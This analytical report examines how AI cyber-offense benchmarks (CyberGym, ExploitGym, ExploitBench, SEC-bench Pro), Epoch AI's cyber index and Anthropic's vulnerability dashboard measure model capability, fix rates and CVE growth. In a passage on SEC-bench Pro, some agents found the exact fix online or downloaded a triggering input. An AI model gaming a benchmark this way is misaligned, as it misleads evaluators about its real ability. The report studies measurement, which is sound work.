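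The 157 successes also show how much a percentage depends on the choice of denominator. Some of the flaws probably can't lead to the required result at all. The benchmark's creators told the research organization Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of the tasks were achievable with defenses off, and Epoch used the midpoint:

157 ÷ 898 = 17% of all tasks

0.65 × 898 ≈ 584 achievable tasks

157 ÷ 584 = 27% of achievable tasks

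The second percentage would be 29% if only 60% of tasks were achievable and 25% if 70% were. It better measures how close a model is to the maximum, but it depends on an estimate of how many tasks are achievable, because nobody has a working exploit for every task. Neither percentage measures how many flaws Mythos Preview could have found by itself.

Newer models have done much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, and noze's commentary on the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. If that is a share of all 898 tasks, the model succeeded on about 381, or 65% of the achievable ones. The table below gives a leading score for each benchmark, but some newer models are missing from the original comparisons and may do better.

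| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, main test | Code and a description of the flaw | Triggering that flaw | Above 90%, claimed by several companies |
| SEC-bench Pro | Files to search, type of flaw, expected error | Triggering that flaw | 58% (GPT-5.5) |
| CyberGym-E2E | Code and tools to build it | Triggering and fixing any flaw | 66% (GPT-5.4) |
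| AnonVul | Disguised software, with code in half the attempts | Achieving the forbidden effect | 23% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| SWE-Test, fixed targets | Code, a branch to reach and feedback on progress | Reaching the branch | 55% (Qwen3.8-Max) |
| ExploitBench | Description and patch | Progress through 16 steps | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitGym | Description and a triggering input | Running unauthorized code through that flaw | 42% (GPT-6 Astra) |

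### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached the score expected on that trend around November, which put it about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

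Some earlier comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that a few of them used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The index mostly measures exploitation. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency. SCONE-Bench requires the model to find the flaw but scores only the finished exploit, so a higher score could come from getting better at either finding flaws or exploiting them. A model could move far up the index by getting much better at building exploits, without finding any more flaws than its predecessor.

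When Epoch AI published the index, the best models had already saturated every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploitation but was unsure how much better the model was at discovery, partly because spending on searches had risen at the same time. The June index doesn't include CyberGym-E2E, AnonVul or SWE-Test, and it predates GPT-6 Astra. The 7-month figure therefore measures one model's lead in the spring of 2026, mostly in exploitation, and shouldn't be read as the current state of either skill.

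### Saturated tests and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. ExploitBench reached this point within months. CyberGym may have reached it well below 100%, because some of its tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it set the maximum at 95% and suspected that the true maximum was lower still. depthfirst found other faulty tasks, in which the description, the patch and the expected result were inconsistent. A company whose score rises from 90% to 95% may only have learned the peculiarities of the test.

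Agents sometimes expose errors in the benchmark itself. In the CyberGym experiments, some of the agents' inputs crashed program versions that were supposed to be fixed. The researchers traced 18 of these cases to patches that hadn't fully removed the flaw, and replaced those versions with later ones. Other crashes led them to zero-days in current software.

The scoring rule can also reject correct answers. Lee and colleagues checked the SEC-bench Pro results against a rule like CyberGym's, which requires the program to crash before the patch and run cleanly after it. The rule rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions, often because the patched program stopped with a harmless error or still crashed from a closely related flaw. Counting every crash in the unpatched version avoids this problem but gives credit for unrelated bugs.

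One way to avoid rejecting correct answers is to run each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the program and have a language model judge the evidence. In a comparison with manual review, 99.1% of the solutions the judge accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones. CyberGym probably rejects a smaller share of correct answers, since its programs are simpler than browser engines and kernels, but these rejections may still make its scores somewhat too low.

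### Remembering or looking up the answer

Historical flaws have public descriptions and fixes, which a model may have seen in training. The usual check is to compare the model's scores on flaws published before and after its training data ends. On CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the CyberGym paper concluded that such contamination had little effect.

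That conclusion is too strong for the GPT-4.1 data, because the model solved only eight of the newer tasks. In CyberGym-E2E, which has the same weakness, GPT-5.2's score dropped from 21.7% to 13.0%, but the drop was again not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5's score didn't drop, so memorization doesn't seem to explain its results. But these checks can easily miss a moderate effect of memorization in the other models.

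Yang and colleagues tested the effect of memory more directly by restoring the names and other identifying details of the software for 20 of AnonVul's flaws. The success rate across six models rose from 21% to 41%. In 31% of the runs with the names visible, the agent referred to specific prior knowledge of the software.

Some of the increase may come from knowledge that would help in a real search, so not all of it should be treated as cheating. For example, a model that knows how Graylog normally handles user accounts can use that knowledge to look for new flaws, since nobody disguises the software in a real search. The experiment doesn't separate this kind of knowledge from memory of published flaws, which doesn't help a model find new ones. Comparing older and newer flaws wouldn't detect general knowledge of a program either, since the model has it in both cases.

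Agents with internet access may be able to look up answers instead of remembering them. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, some agents found the exact fix online or downloaded an input that triggered the flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs. The researchers then cut off internet access and stopped crediting solutions that needed administrator rights when the original flaw did not, and GPT-5.5's score fell to 106. Because the two changes came together, the drop doesn't show how much internet access alone had helped.

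Other benchmark designers try to use answers that nobody has published. SWE-Test hides the inputs that reach its branches, and most ExploitGym flaws have no complete public exploit. Designers can also keep replacing the flaws. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Training on public accounts of the older flaws could explain part of the gap. The new flaws could also be harder, perhaps because defenders had already removed the easier ones. Either way, the 100% score is a poor guide to how the model would do on a newly patched flaw.

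### Budgets, scaffolds and safety filters

A score also depends on how much the agent may spend. In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 found and correctly fixed a flaw in 37.9% of tasks with a $10 limit and 62.6% without one. GPT-5.4, which costs less per token (the unit of text for which AI companies bill), managed 65.9% within the limit. It led Opus by 28 percentage points when both had the $10 limit and by about 3 when only Opus had no limit, though GPT-5.4 might also have improved without one.

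Time limits also make scores harder to interpret. On SEC-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved 31% of all tasks but 78% of those it finished, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. The 78% overstates Opus 4.6's ability if, as is likely, the tasks it finished were the easier ones. Lee and colleagues use the share of all tasks as the main score and argue that finishing on time is part of the task.

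Lee and Brumley instead limit ExploitBench runs to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, to avoid penalizing a model for its maker's high prices or slow servers. Under this limit, an average run still cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5. They also count the best result from three attempts, whereas ExploitGym allows one, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

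The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On SWE-Test's fixed targets, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of the tasks with Claude Code, 16.7% with its maker's own agent software and 3.7% with Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. Shi and colleagues recommend that rankings state the scaffold and how much reasoning the model was set to do. Comparisons may be unequal even when rankings state both. In ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview had an instruction file that the other models did not.

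Safety filters can make a capable model score poorly. Yang and colleagues list all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's AnonVul attempts as blocked, so the benchmark provides no estimate of its ability. The ExploitGym scores come from special access programs in which the companies switched their filters off. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and in 88% of tasks the filters stopped it before it used any tools. GPT-5.5's 120 successes are evidence of what it can do without those filters, but an ordinary customer using the same prompt in May 2026 would have got no exploits.

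## Counting vulnerabilities that are reported but not patched

A benchmark task ends when the agent's input or fix passes the test, but a flaw in real software remains until the maintainer fixes it. AI systems now seem to find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of what its Claude models have found in open-source projects. On November 2, 2026, it showed 37,966 candidate flaws and 629 known patches.

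The gap could mean that many candidates are worthless, that maintainers can't keep up, or that nobody has told the maintainers about most of the findings. The dashboard has enough detail to partly separate these explanations. It covers only the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic wrote in May that its Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, but gave no total for how many they had fixed.

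### From candidate to patch

The stages below follow the dashboard and its glossary, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | What it counts | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that an outside security firm has checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged to be real | 6,009 |
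| Reported | Findings sent to the maintainer | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that drew a response from the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a later fix | 629 |

Findings can skip stages in the table. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through the six outside firms that review candidates. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers and warns that they may include false positives. An acknowledgment means only that the maintainer replied, perhaps to disagree. A patch counts even if the maintainer never replied, so some of the 629 patched flaws are not among the 3,635 acknowledged ones.

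Subtracting the patches from the reports leaves 4,458 reported findings without a known fix. Lbath and colleagues split the same totals by route. (They put nine more reports on the reviewed route than the dashboard does, which hardly matters.)

| Route | Reported | Patched | No known patch | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 1,407 | 25% |
| Sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 3,051 | 5% |
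| Total | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 | 12% |

The best-supported count of known, unpatched flaws is 1,407, because a firm has reproduced each of these flaws and a maintainer has received a report of it. The count of 3,051 includes an unknown number of mistakes.

Many other confirmed flaws have not reached maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through them, a difference of 4,147. Some of these are duplicates or flaws others had already reported. Anthropic says many others are real bugs it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Maintainers can't be blamed for leaving those unpatched.

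### The same patches, different fix rates

A fix rate is the number of patched vulnerabilities divided by a stated base. The choice of base changes the result several times over:

629 ÷ 37,966 candidates = 1.7%

629 ÷ 5,087 reported findings = 12.4%

The 1.7% is the share of all the candidates Claude has flagged that have led to a known fix. It is low partly because roughly 28,000 of them had neither gone through outside review nor gone directly to a maintainer, so it reflects Anthropic's own backlog as well as the maintainers'. The 12.4% is the share of reports that have led to a known fix, so it better measures what happens after maintainers hear about a flaw.

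Even the 12.4% depends heavily on which reports Anthropic chooses to send. It is a weighted average of 25% for reviewed reports and 5% for direct ones, which make up 63% of the total. A program can therefore raise its fix rate while getting fewer flaws fixed. If Anthropic had sent only the reviewed reports, its fix rate would have been twice as high, but maintainers might have fixed 165 fewer flaws.

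The share of reported vulnerabilities that have been patched has risen since the dashboard appeared. In a message to a security mailing list titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first figures, from May 22, as 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 patches, or 6.1%. By November, the number of reports had tripled and the fix rate had doubled, but the number of vulnerabilities without a known fix had also grown, from 1,499 to 4,458.

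Review has fallen further behind discovery. According to a copy of the May dashboard, Anthropic had 23,019 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 1,900. Over about the next five months, Claude added 14,947 candidates and the firms reviewed 4,476, or more than three new candidates for each one reviewed.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributed the backlog to the company's limited human capacity to check findings. The new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers receive unreviewed reports immediately, and curl uses it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service shortens Anthropic's queue by leaving the checking to maintainers. If many projects join, the number of reports could rise and the fix rate fall even if maintainers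 fix real vulnerabilities as quickly as before.

### Late, hidden and duplicate entries

Many of the unpatched reports are new. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,298 reported findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 202 were fixed and 2,096 were not. By November 2, the dashboard showed 5,087 reports. If the September ledger was complete, maintainers had had at least 2,789 of the November reports (55%) for less than the 90 days the policy allowed.

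A fairer fix rate would be the share of reports patched within a fixed time, such as 90 days after each report. It can't be calculated from the dashboard's totals, which mix reports that are months old with some from the previous week.

The age of the reports cannot explain all of the gap. When Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines in November, it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without being made public. It gave their maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports. It did not say how many flaws had passed the deadline.

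Some flaws on the list may already be fixed. Maintainers often change the code without publishing a security notice, so Anthropic has to find those fixes itself, and in May it was using Claude to do so. Anthropic describes its count of 629 patches as complete only to its knowledge. The true number is probably higher, but nobody outside the company has published an estimate of how much higher.

The number of security notices is a poor measure of how many flaws have been patched. By November 2, Anthropic's findings had received 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Either kind may exist before there is a patch, and one flaw can have both, so adding up identifiers would count some flaws several times. Among the entries for FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, one finding appears under two CVE numbers, and three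 advisories each list the same three findings.

Duplicates also affect the number of reports. In the November update, the totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgments were lower than a month earlier. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to duplicate its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the number of duplicates as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another, up from two in September. Anthropic was right to remove them, but doing so raised the fix rate without any more vulnerabilities being fixed. If all 1,654 had been among the reports, leaving them in would have put the rate at 9.3% instead of 12.4%.

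Other real flaws will never get a patch. A firm may confirm a bug that the maintainer later declines to fix, perhaps because the faulty code is hard to reach or the project does not promise to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these "won't fix" cases as true positives, along with real bugs that it later learns someone had already reported. A 100% fix rate is therefore unrealistic. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this is not the share that maintainers would accept as new vulnerabilities needing a fix.

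Another problem with the 94.2% is that part of the rise from 91.4% in August may come from changes to earlier results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the dashboard's figures for August 26, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By November they had reviewed another 1,368, but the number unconfirmed had fallen to 367. Confirming new findings can't reduce that number, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count. Anthropic's notes on the changes between updates don't mention this.

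The 94.2% also can't be applied to the candidates that no firm has reviewed, to conclude that nearly 36,000 of the 37,966 were real, because the unreviewed candidates are probably much less serious on average. Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity, and Claude had given one of those ratings to 77% of the firm-reviewed findings in the ledger. In May, only 27% of all candidates had such a rating. The batch that OSS Scanner sent curl in November may be a better guide to less serious findings. Most of the findings in that batch were real mistakes, but few were vulnerabilities.

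### The ledger of hashes

Anthropic keeps the details of unpatched flaws secret, but uses hashes to try to show that it isn't inventing or rewriting its findings. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from a document. Changing a single character in the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out a detailed report from its hash.

For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes a file with the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It puts a hash of the file in a public ledger. Once the disclosure window has closed, it normally publishes the file, and anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic had written exactly that report by the time the hash became public. If it had lowered Claude's original severity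 rating after a maintainer disagreed, for example, the hashes would not match.

The match doesn't show whether the flaw is real, whether an AI system found it without help, or when the maintainer received the report. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when the hash appeared in public, and only if someone saved a copy of the ledger that day. Garrity found that by September Anthropic had updated the ledger in just two large batches, so this date is rough.

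Until the details are public, outsiders can't tell whether a hash belongs to a serious vulnerability or a worthless report. If Anthropic withdraws a finding at this stage, the hash stays on the list but the contents stay secret, so readers can count withdrawals but can't judge the reasons for them. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the report and lists it again under a new hash, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean the finding was wrong.

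The ledger is also far from a complete record of what Claude has found. On November 2 it had 7,349 entries, about 19% of the number of candidates. Readers can't tell from the hashes whether Anthropic left out findings that would have made Claude look worse.

### VulnCheck's audits

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has examined these figures more closely than any other outsider. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and exploits, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that other public sources are incomplete, and Garrity's September post ends with an advertisement for its services. But the ledger is public, so others can check the counts.

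The main discrepancy is that the dashboard shows many more patches than the ledger. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted only 27 fixed findings in the ledger. The difference has continued through later updates.

| Audit | Patched on the dashboard | Fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| June | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

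Anthropic's notes do not directly explain the difference. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which may delay updates to the ledger. That could explain some missing recent fixes, but the November ledger still has barely half as many fixes as the dashboard had in September. Incomplete bookkeeping also seems a likely cause, because in September the separate list of CVE records had 70 entries while the ledger had 82, and the list of GitHub advisories had 49 while the ledger had 77.

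In its November post, VulnCheck reports only 15 more fixes since September and calls this damning. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same two months. VulnCheck's own list of CVE records credited to Anthropic had reached 442, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A CVE record doesn't prove that a patch exists, and some of the 442 may come from other Anthropic research. Still, the list makes it more likely that the ledger is out of date than that maintainers have nearly stopped fixing these flaws.

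The post also wrongly treats the increase in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. If the flaw was already known outside the company, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. The roughly 1,650 duplicates are therefore evidence of repeated work by Claude and poor sorting by Anthropic, not of how often others found the same flaws.

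Garrity has better evidence of rediscovery in 18 findings that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. For example, the security company AISLE had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. More such cases are likely if confirmed findings wait for months.

VulnCheck also suspected an error in the November ledger that inflated the number of findings marked as disclosed. The published totals do have an overlap:

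5,087 disclosed + 217 fixed + 419 withdrawn + 1,654 duplicates = 7,377

That is 28 more than the number of entries. The simplest explanation is that the 5,087 includes the fixed findings, since the dashboard shows the same number as the total for all reports, patched or not. That would leave 189 entries, which could be findings that Anthropic had not yet reported. An outsider can't confirm this from the totals alone.

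Anthropic seems to have made corrections in response to some of the criticism. The June ledger left out CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had used as an example when it announced Mythos Preview. It also gave CVE numbers for only 14 of the 27 fixed findings, although all 27 had one. The November dashboard lists the FreeBSD flaw and many more CVE records. Anthropic has also added definitions and notes on its changes, and says it will leave its corrections visible.

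Others have been more suspicious of the low number of patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). In May, Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number: most reports were recent, it was missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Garrity's June audit supports the first reason. It found ten unpublished reports past the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Most of the other reports must therefore have been less than six weeks old when the dashboard appeared on May 22. This reason is weaker for the November figures, because by then maintainers had had plenty of time to patch the vulnerabilities in those early reports.

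### How many of the flaws are serious

In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. It had rated 6,202 candidates that severe, and multiplied this number by 62.4%, the share of reviewed ones whose rating had held up:

6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

The calculation assumes that the 4,450 candidates still waiting for review would be confirmed at the same rate as those already reviewed. If they were confirmed at only half that rate, the total would be about 2,480. The May update doesn't explain how Anthropic chose which serious candidates to review first, so readers can't tell whether the reviewed ones were typical. Reviewing a random sample would have provided much better evidence.

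The estimate also treats each finding as a separate flaw, and Anthropic has since found many duplicates. But it leaves out any serious flaws that Claude had rated medium or low. The November dashboard shows that the firms gave a high or critical rating to 38 of the 438 findings that Claude had rated lower. The 3,900 is best read as a rough projection, and 1,094 as the number that reviewers had confirmed.

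By November, Claude and the firms seemed to agree on severity much more often. They gave exactly the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373 of them (96%) were that severe. In May, the firms had agreed on only 69% of the valid findings that Claude rated high or critical.

Claude may have become better at judging severity, but the two groups of findings also differ. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first. If a firm decides that a supposedly critical flaw is minor, that finding is less likely to reach the ledger. This selection could have removed much of the disagreement. In the November comparison, Claude rated severity higher than the firms did in 169 cases and lower in 56.

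Maintainers disagree with Claude much more. According to Garrity, among the findings that had both ratings in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Anthropic explains that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a finding. Garrity suspects that Claude's instructions for rating severity are too general. The ledger does not include the components of a CVSS score, such as whether an attacker first needs an account on the system, so outsiders can't see where a disagreement comes from.

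The 51.3% isn't an estimate for all of Claude's findings either, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and many flaws don't have one yet. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat Claude's rating as final. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic would generally accept the maintainer's rating when the two differ. From January the rating will also affect the disclosure deadline.

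### How other programs compare

Lbath and colleagues compared Anthropic's fix rates with those of other programs, which they grouped by how the finder works with the code's owners. Several of these programs began before language models could find vulnerabilities.

| Program | Period or date of count | Reported | Fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of the project's own workflow** | | | | |
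| OSS-Fuzz | Within 90 days, 2021 study | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Selected reports to outside maintainers** | | | | |
| Project Zero | 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | | | |
| syzbot | Within 90 days, 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
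| Anthropic, reviewed | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, direct | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Project Zero is a team of Google security researchers. Syzbot automatically reports bugs that a fuzzer finds in the Linux kernel. Patch the Planet is a program of the security firm Trail of Bits.

The programs that send reports in bulk have fix rates of 5 to 26%, and the others have rates of 58 to 94%. Part of the explanation may well be that maintainers fix carefully selected reports and ignore large batches, since a maintainer can give each report more attention when there are three than when there are three hundred. But Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs also differ in their targets and in how valid, severe and old the flaws are.

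The most obvious difference is how long maintainers had to respond. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot each have a rate for fixes within 90 days. The Anthropic figures include reports that had just been sent, and probably more than half were less than 90 days old. Project Zero's count, from February 2022, covers reports made from 2019 to 2021, so most maintainers had had much longer to respond.

Many of the unfixed reports may also be wrong. XBOW's 12% is the share of all 1,060 reports that were fixed, but the bounty programs had judged only about 640 of them genuine when XBOW published its results. The fix rate among those would be about 20%. Nobody has published how many of Anthropic's direct reports are genuine, so their fix rate can't be adjusted in the same way.

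Patch rates for Anthropic's direct and reviewed reports are hard to compare, even though the same company and models produced the findings, because the reports differed greatly in severity. As of May, Claude had rated 175 of the 1,129 direct reports (16%) high or critical. Anthropic's total of 530 serious reports implies that about 355 of the 467 reviewed ones (76%) were that severe. Maintainers who deal with serious flaws first would fix more of the reviewed reports even if they trusted both kinds equally.

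The direct route has also changed. The May dashboard described its direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request, but the November version gives this as only one of the reasons for sending them, so some maintainers may now be receiving unreviewed reports they never asked for. To learn how much outside review raises the fix rate, Anthropic would have to choose at random which of a set of similar findings to review.

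Syzbot's reports do not come from a language model, and maintainers still fixed only 26% of the bugs within 90 days, so a low fix rate does not prove that AI-written reports are unusually poor. Syzbot's low rate may partly reflect neglected areas of the kernel. OSS-Fuzz also sends thousands of automated reports, but projects fixed 71% of them within 90 days. Projects that use OSS-Fuzz build it into their own development process, so they have prepared for its reports and probably want them.

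Including a patch with the report may help get a flaw fixed. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. The two percentages have different denominators, and the program may have written patches mainly for flaws that were easier to fix or in more active projects.

The gap is smaller where companies scan their own code. Lbath and colleagues found that three large vendors had shipped many times more fixes than before. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed this largely to companies fixing their own software. Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities the product had found, so we can't calculate a fix rate to compare with the others.

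### How long a fix takes

A fix rate measures the share of reported flaws that have a patch at a given time, while the time to fix measures how long the patched ones took. In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This is much faster than the usual 90-day deadline, but the average includes only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. By then, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch. Most reports were still recent, so the average did not yet include the slow fixes.

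The Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians of 96 to 119 days cover a much longer period. Lbath and colleagues calculated them from a sample of 1,417 of the program's 14,738 advisories. In the most recent quarter, the median was 148 days, the highest in the series and above the program's 120-day deadline. The data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, too few to show that maintainers have started to fall behind.

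None of the advisories in this sample credits an AI system, so the sample can't show how quickly companies fix AI-found flaws. It could show whether a flood of AI reports has delayed work on other flaws, and until the last few weeks there was no clear sign of that. However, the medians again leave out flaws without a fix, so they would not change if companies left more reports unfixed and fixed the rest at the same speed.

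The deadline may also affect the result. The yearly medians are just below the 120 days that the Zero Day Initiative allows, and companies that schedule fixes around that deadline may finish at about the same time each year whatever their workload. Deadlines also vary widely between programs. OpenAI leaves its timelines open-ended by default, while Anthropic's new limits of 30 or 45 days will not apply to unreviewed findings. Under Anthropic's new policy, maintainers may fix the flaws it reports sooner by putting them ahead of other work, without fixing more flaws overall.

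Chrome has no such slowdown. According to Lbath and colleagues, its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report credited an AI system, they took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or more urgent, or the flaws may have been easier to fix. Chrome also has a large paid security team, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast volunteers can fix flaws.

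## The rise in published vulnerabilities and the part AI played

Only a few programs publish fix rates, but the CVE list covers published vulnerabilities in all kinds of software. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, an increase of 126%. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Most of the growth came after June. According to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), the count for the first half of the year was nearly 50% higher than for the first half of 2025.

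More vulnerabilities have been published in 2026 than forecasters expected. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicts each year's total largely from past totals. In February it forecast close to 60,000 records for 2026, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported. In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). If November and December match October, the year will end with about 123,600 records.

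Trackers count differently, so it is safest to compare figures from the same tracker. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 published vulnerabilities in January, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is 17% more than Lbath and colleagues found for the same month. VulnCheck put the year's total at 93,450 on November 9 and 100,222 on November 13. At October's pace, four days would add only about 2,200 records, so the two figures were probably counted differently.

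Monthly figures also depend on when people publish. Jericho (2026) points out in *what do 2025 cve numbers mean* that the Linux kernel team can go weeks without issuing a record and then issue a large batch. Help Net Security adds that a dip often means staff were on vacation or sick.

### Who issued the new records

GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft account for two thirds of the increase, so a policy change at one or two of these issuers could greatly affect the total. But the remaining third is about 16,700 records, equal to 42% of all records from the same months of 2025. About two thirds of the largest issuers published more than before, and the number of records rose for every type of flaw.

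Lbath and colleagues also compared the records that companies and projects issue for their own software with those from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs. Records from the software's owners rose 2.8 times, after never growing by more than 1.3 times in a year between 2019 and 2025. Third parties' records rose 1.6 times, although they had been growing faster than the owners' since 2022.

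If both multiples cover the same ten months, they are enough to work out roughly how much each group added:

owners + third parties = 39,638 in 2025

2.8 × owners + 1.6 × third parties = 89,749 in 2026

| Issuers | January–October 2025 | January–October 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the software | about 21,900 | about 61,400 | 79% |
| Third parties | about 17,700 | about 28,300 | 21% |

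Because the published multiples are rounded, the owners' share could be anywhere from 75 to 82%. The split is also rough because it relies on how the CVE Program classifies each issuer. GitHub and VulnCheck both assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software, and depending on how the program classifies them, some of their records may be counted in the owners' share.

Lbath and colleagues think the reversal suggests that owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. The owners always had access to their code, so access cannot explain why they suddenly found more flaws. But they may have started recording more of what they find. In July, the kernel developer gregkh posted counts for the first half of 2026 that put Linux first, with 2,308 records, and complained that other vendors submit only the flaws they choose to. A company that began publishing records for flaws it used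 to fix silently would add to the count without finding more flaws. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the new records come from such changes.

An owner's output can grow quickly, as Microsoft's did. Microsoft had 843 records in gregkh's count for the first six months of the year. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the company fixed 622 flaws in its July monthly release.

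### Whether the flaws are more severe

The share of scored records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July through October 2026. The total number of records also more than doubled, so the number rated high or critical grew even faster.

A shift in the mix of issuers could explain this change if those that tend to give high scores had grown the most. Lbath and colleagues tested this by holding the mix at that of 2025. The share still rose by four points a year before the surge, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025, and then by eleven points to 57% in the later months of 2026. It also rose when they compared the same types of flaw. Some recent Linux kernel records had no score yet, so the latest figure may still change.

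Trend Micro reports that the share of critical vulnerabilities has roughly halved as the total has grown. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other result, because the combined share of high and critical vulnerabilities can rise while the critical share falls if most of the additional ones are rated high. It is hard to interpret a headline about severity without knowing which of these categories it covers.

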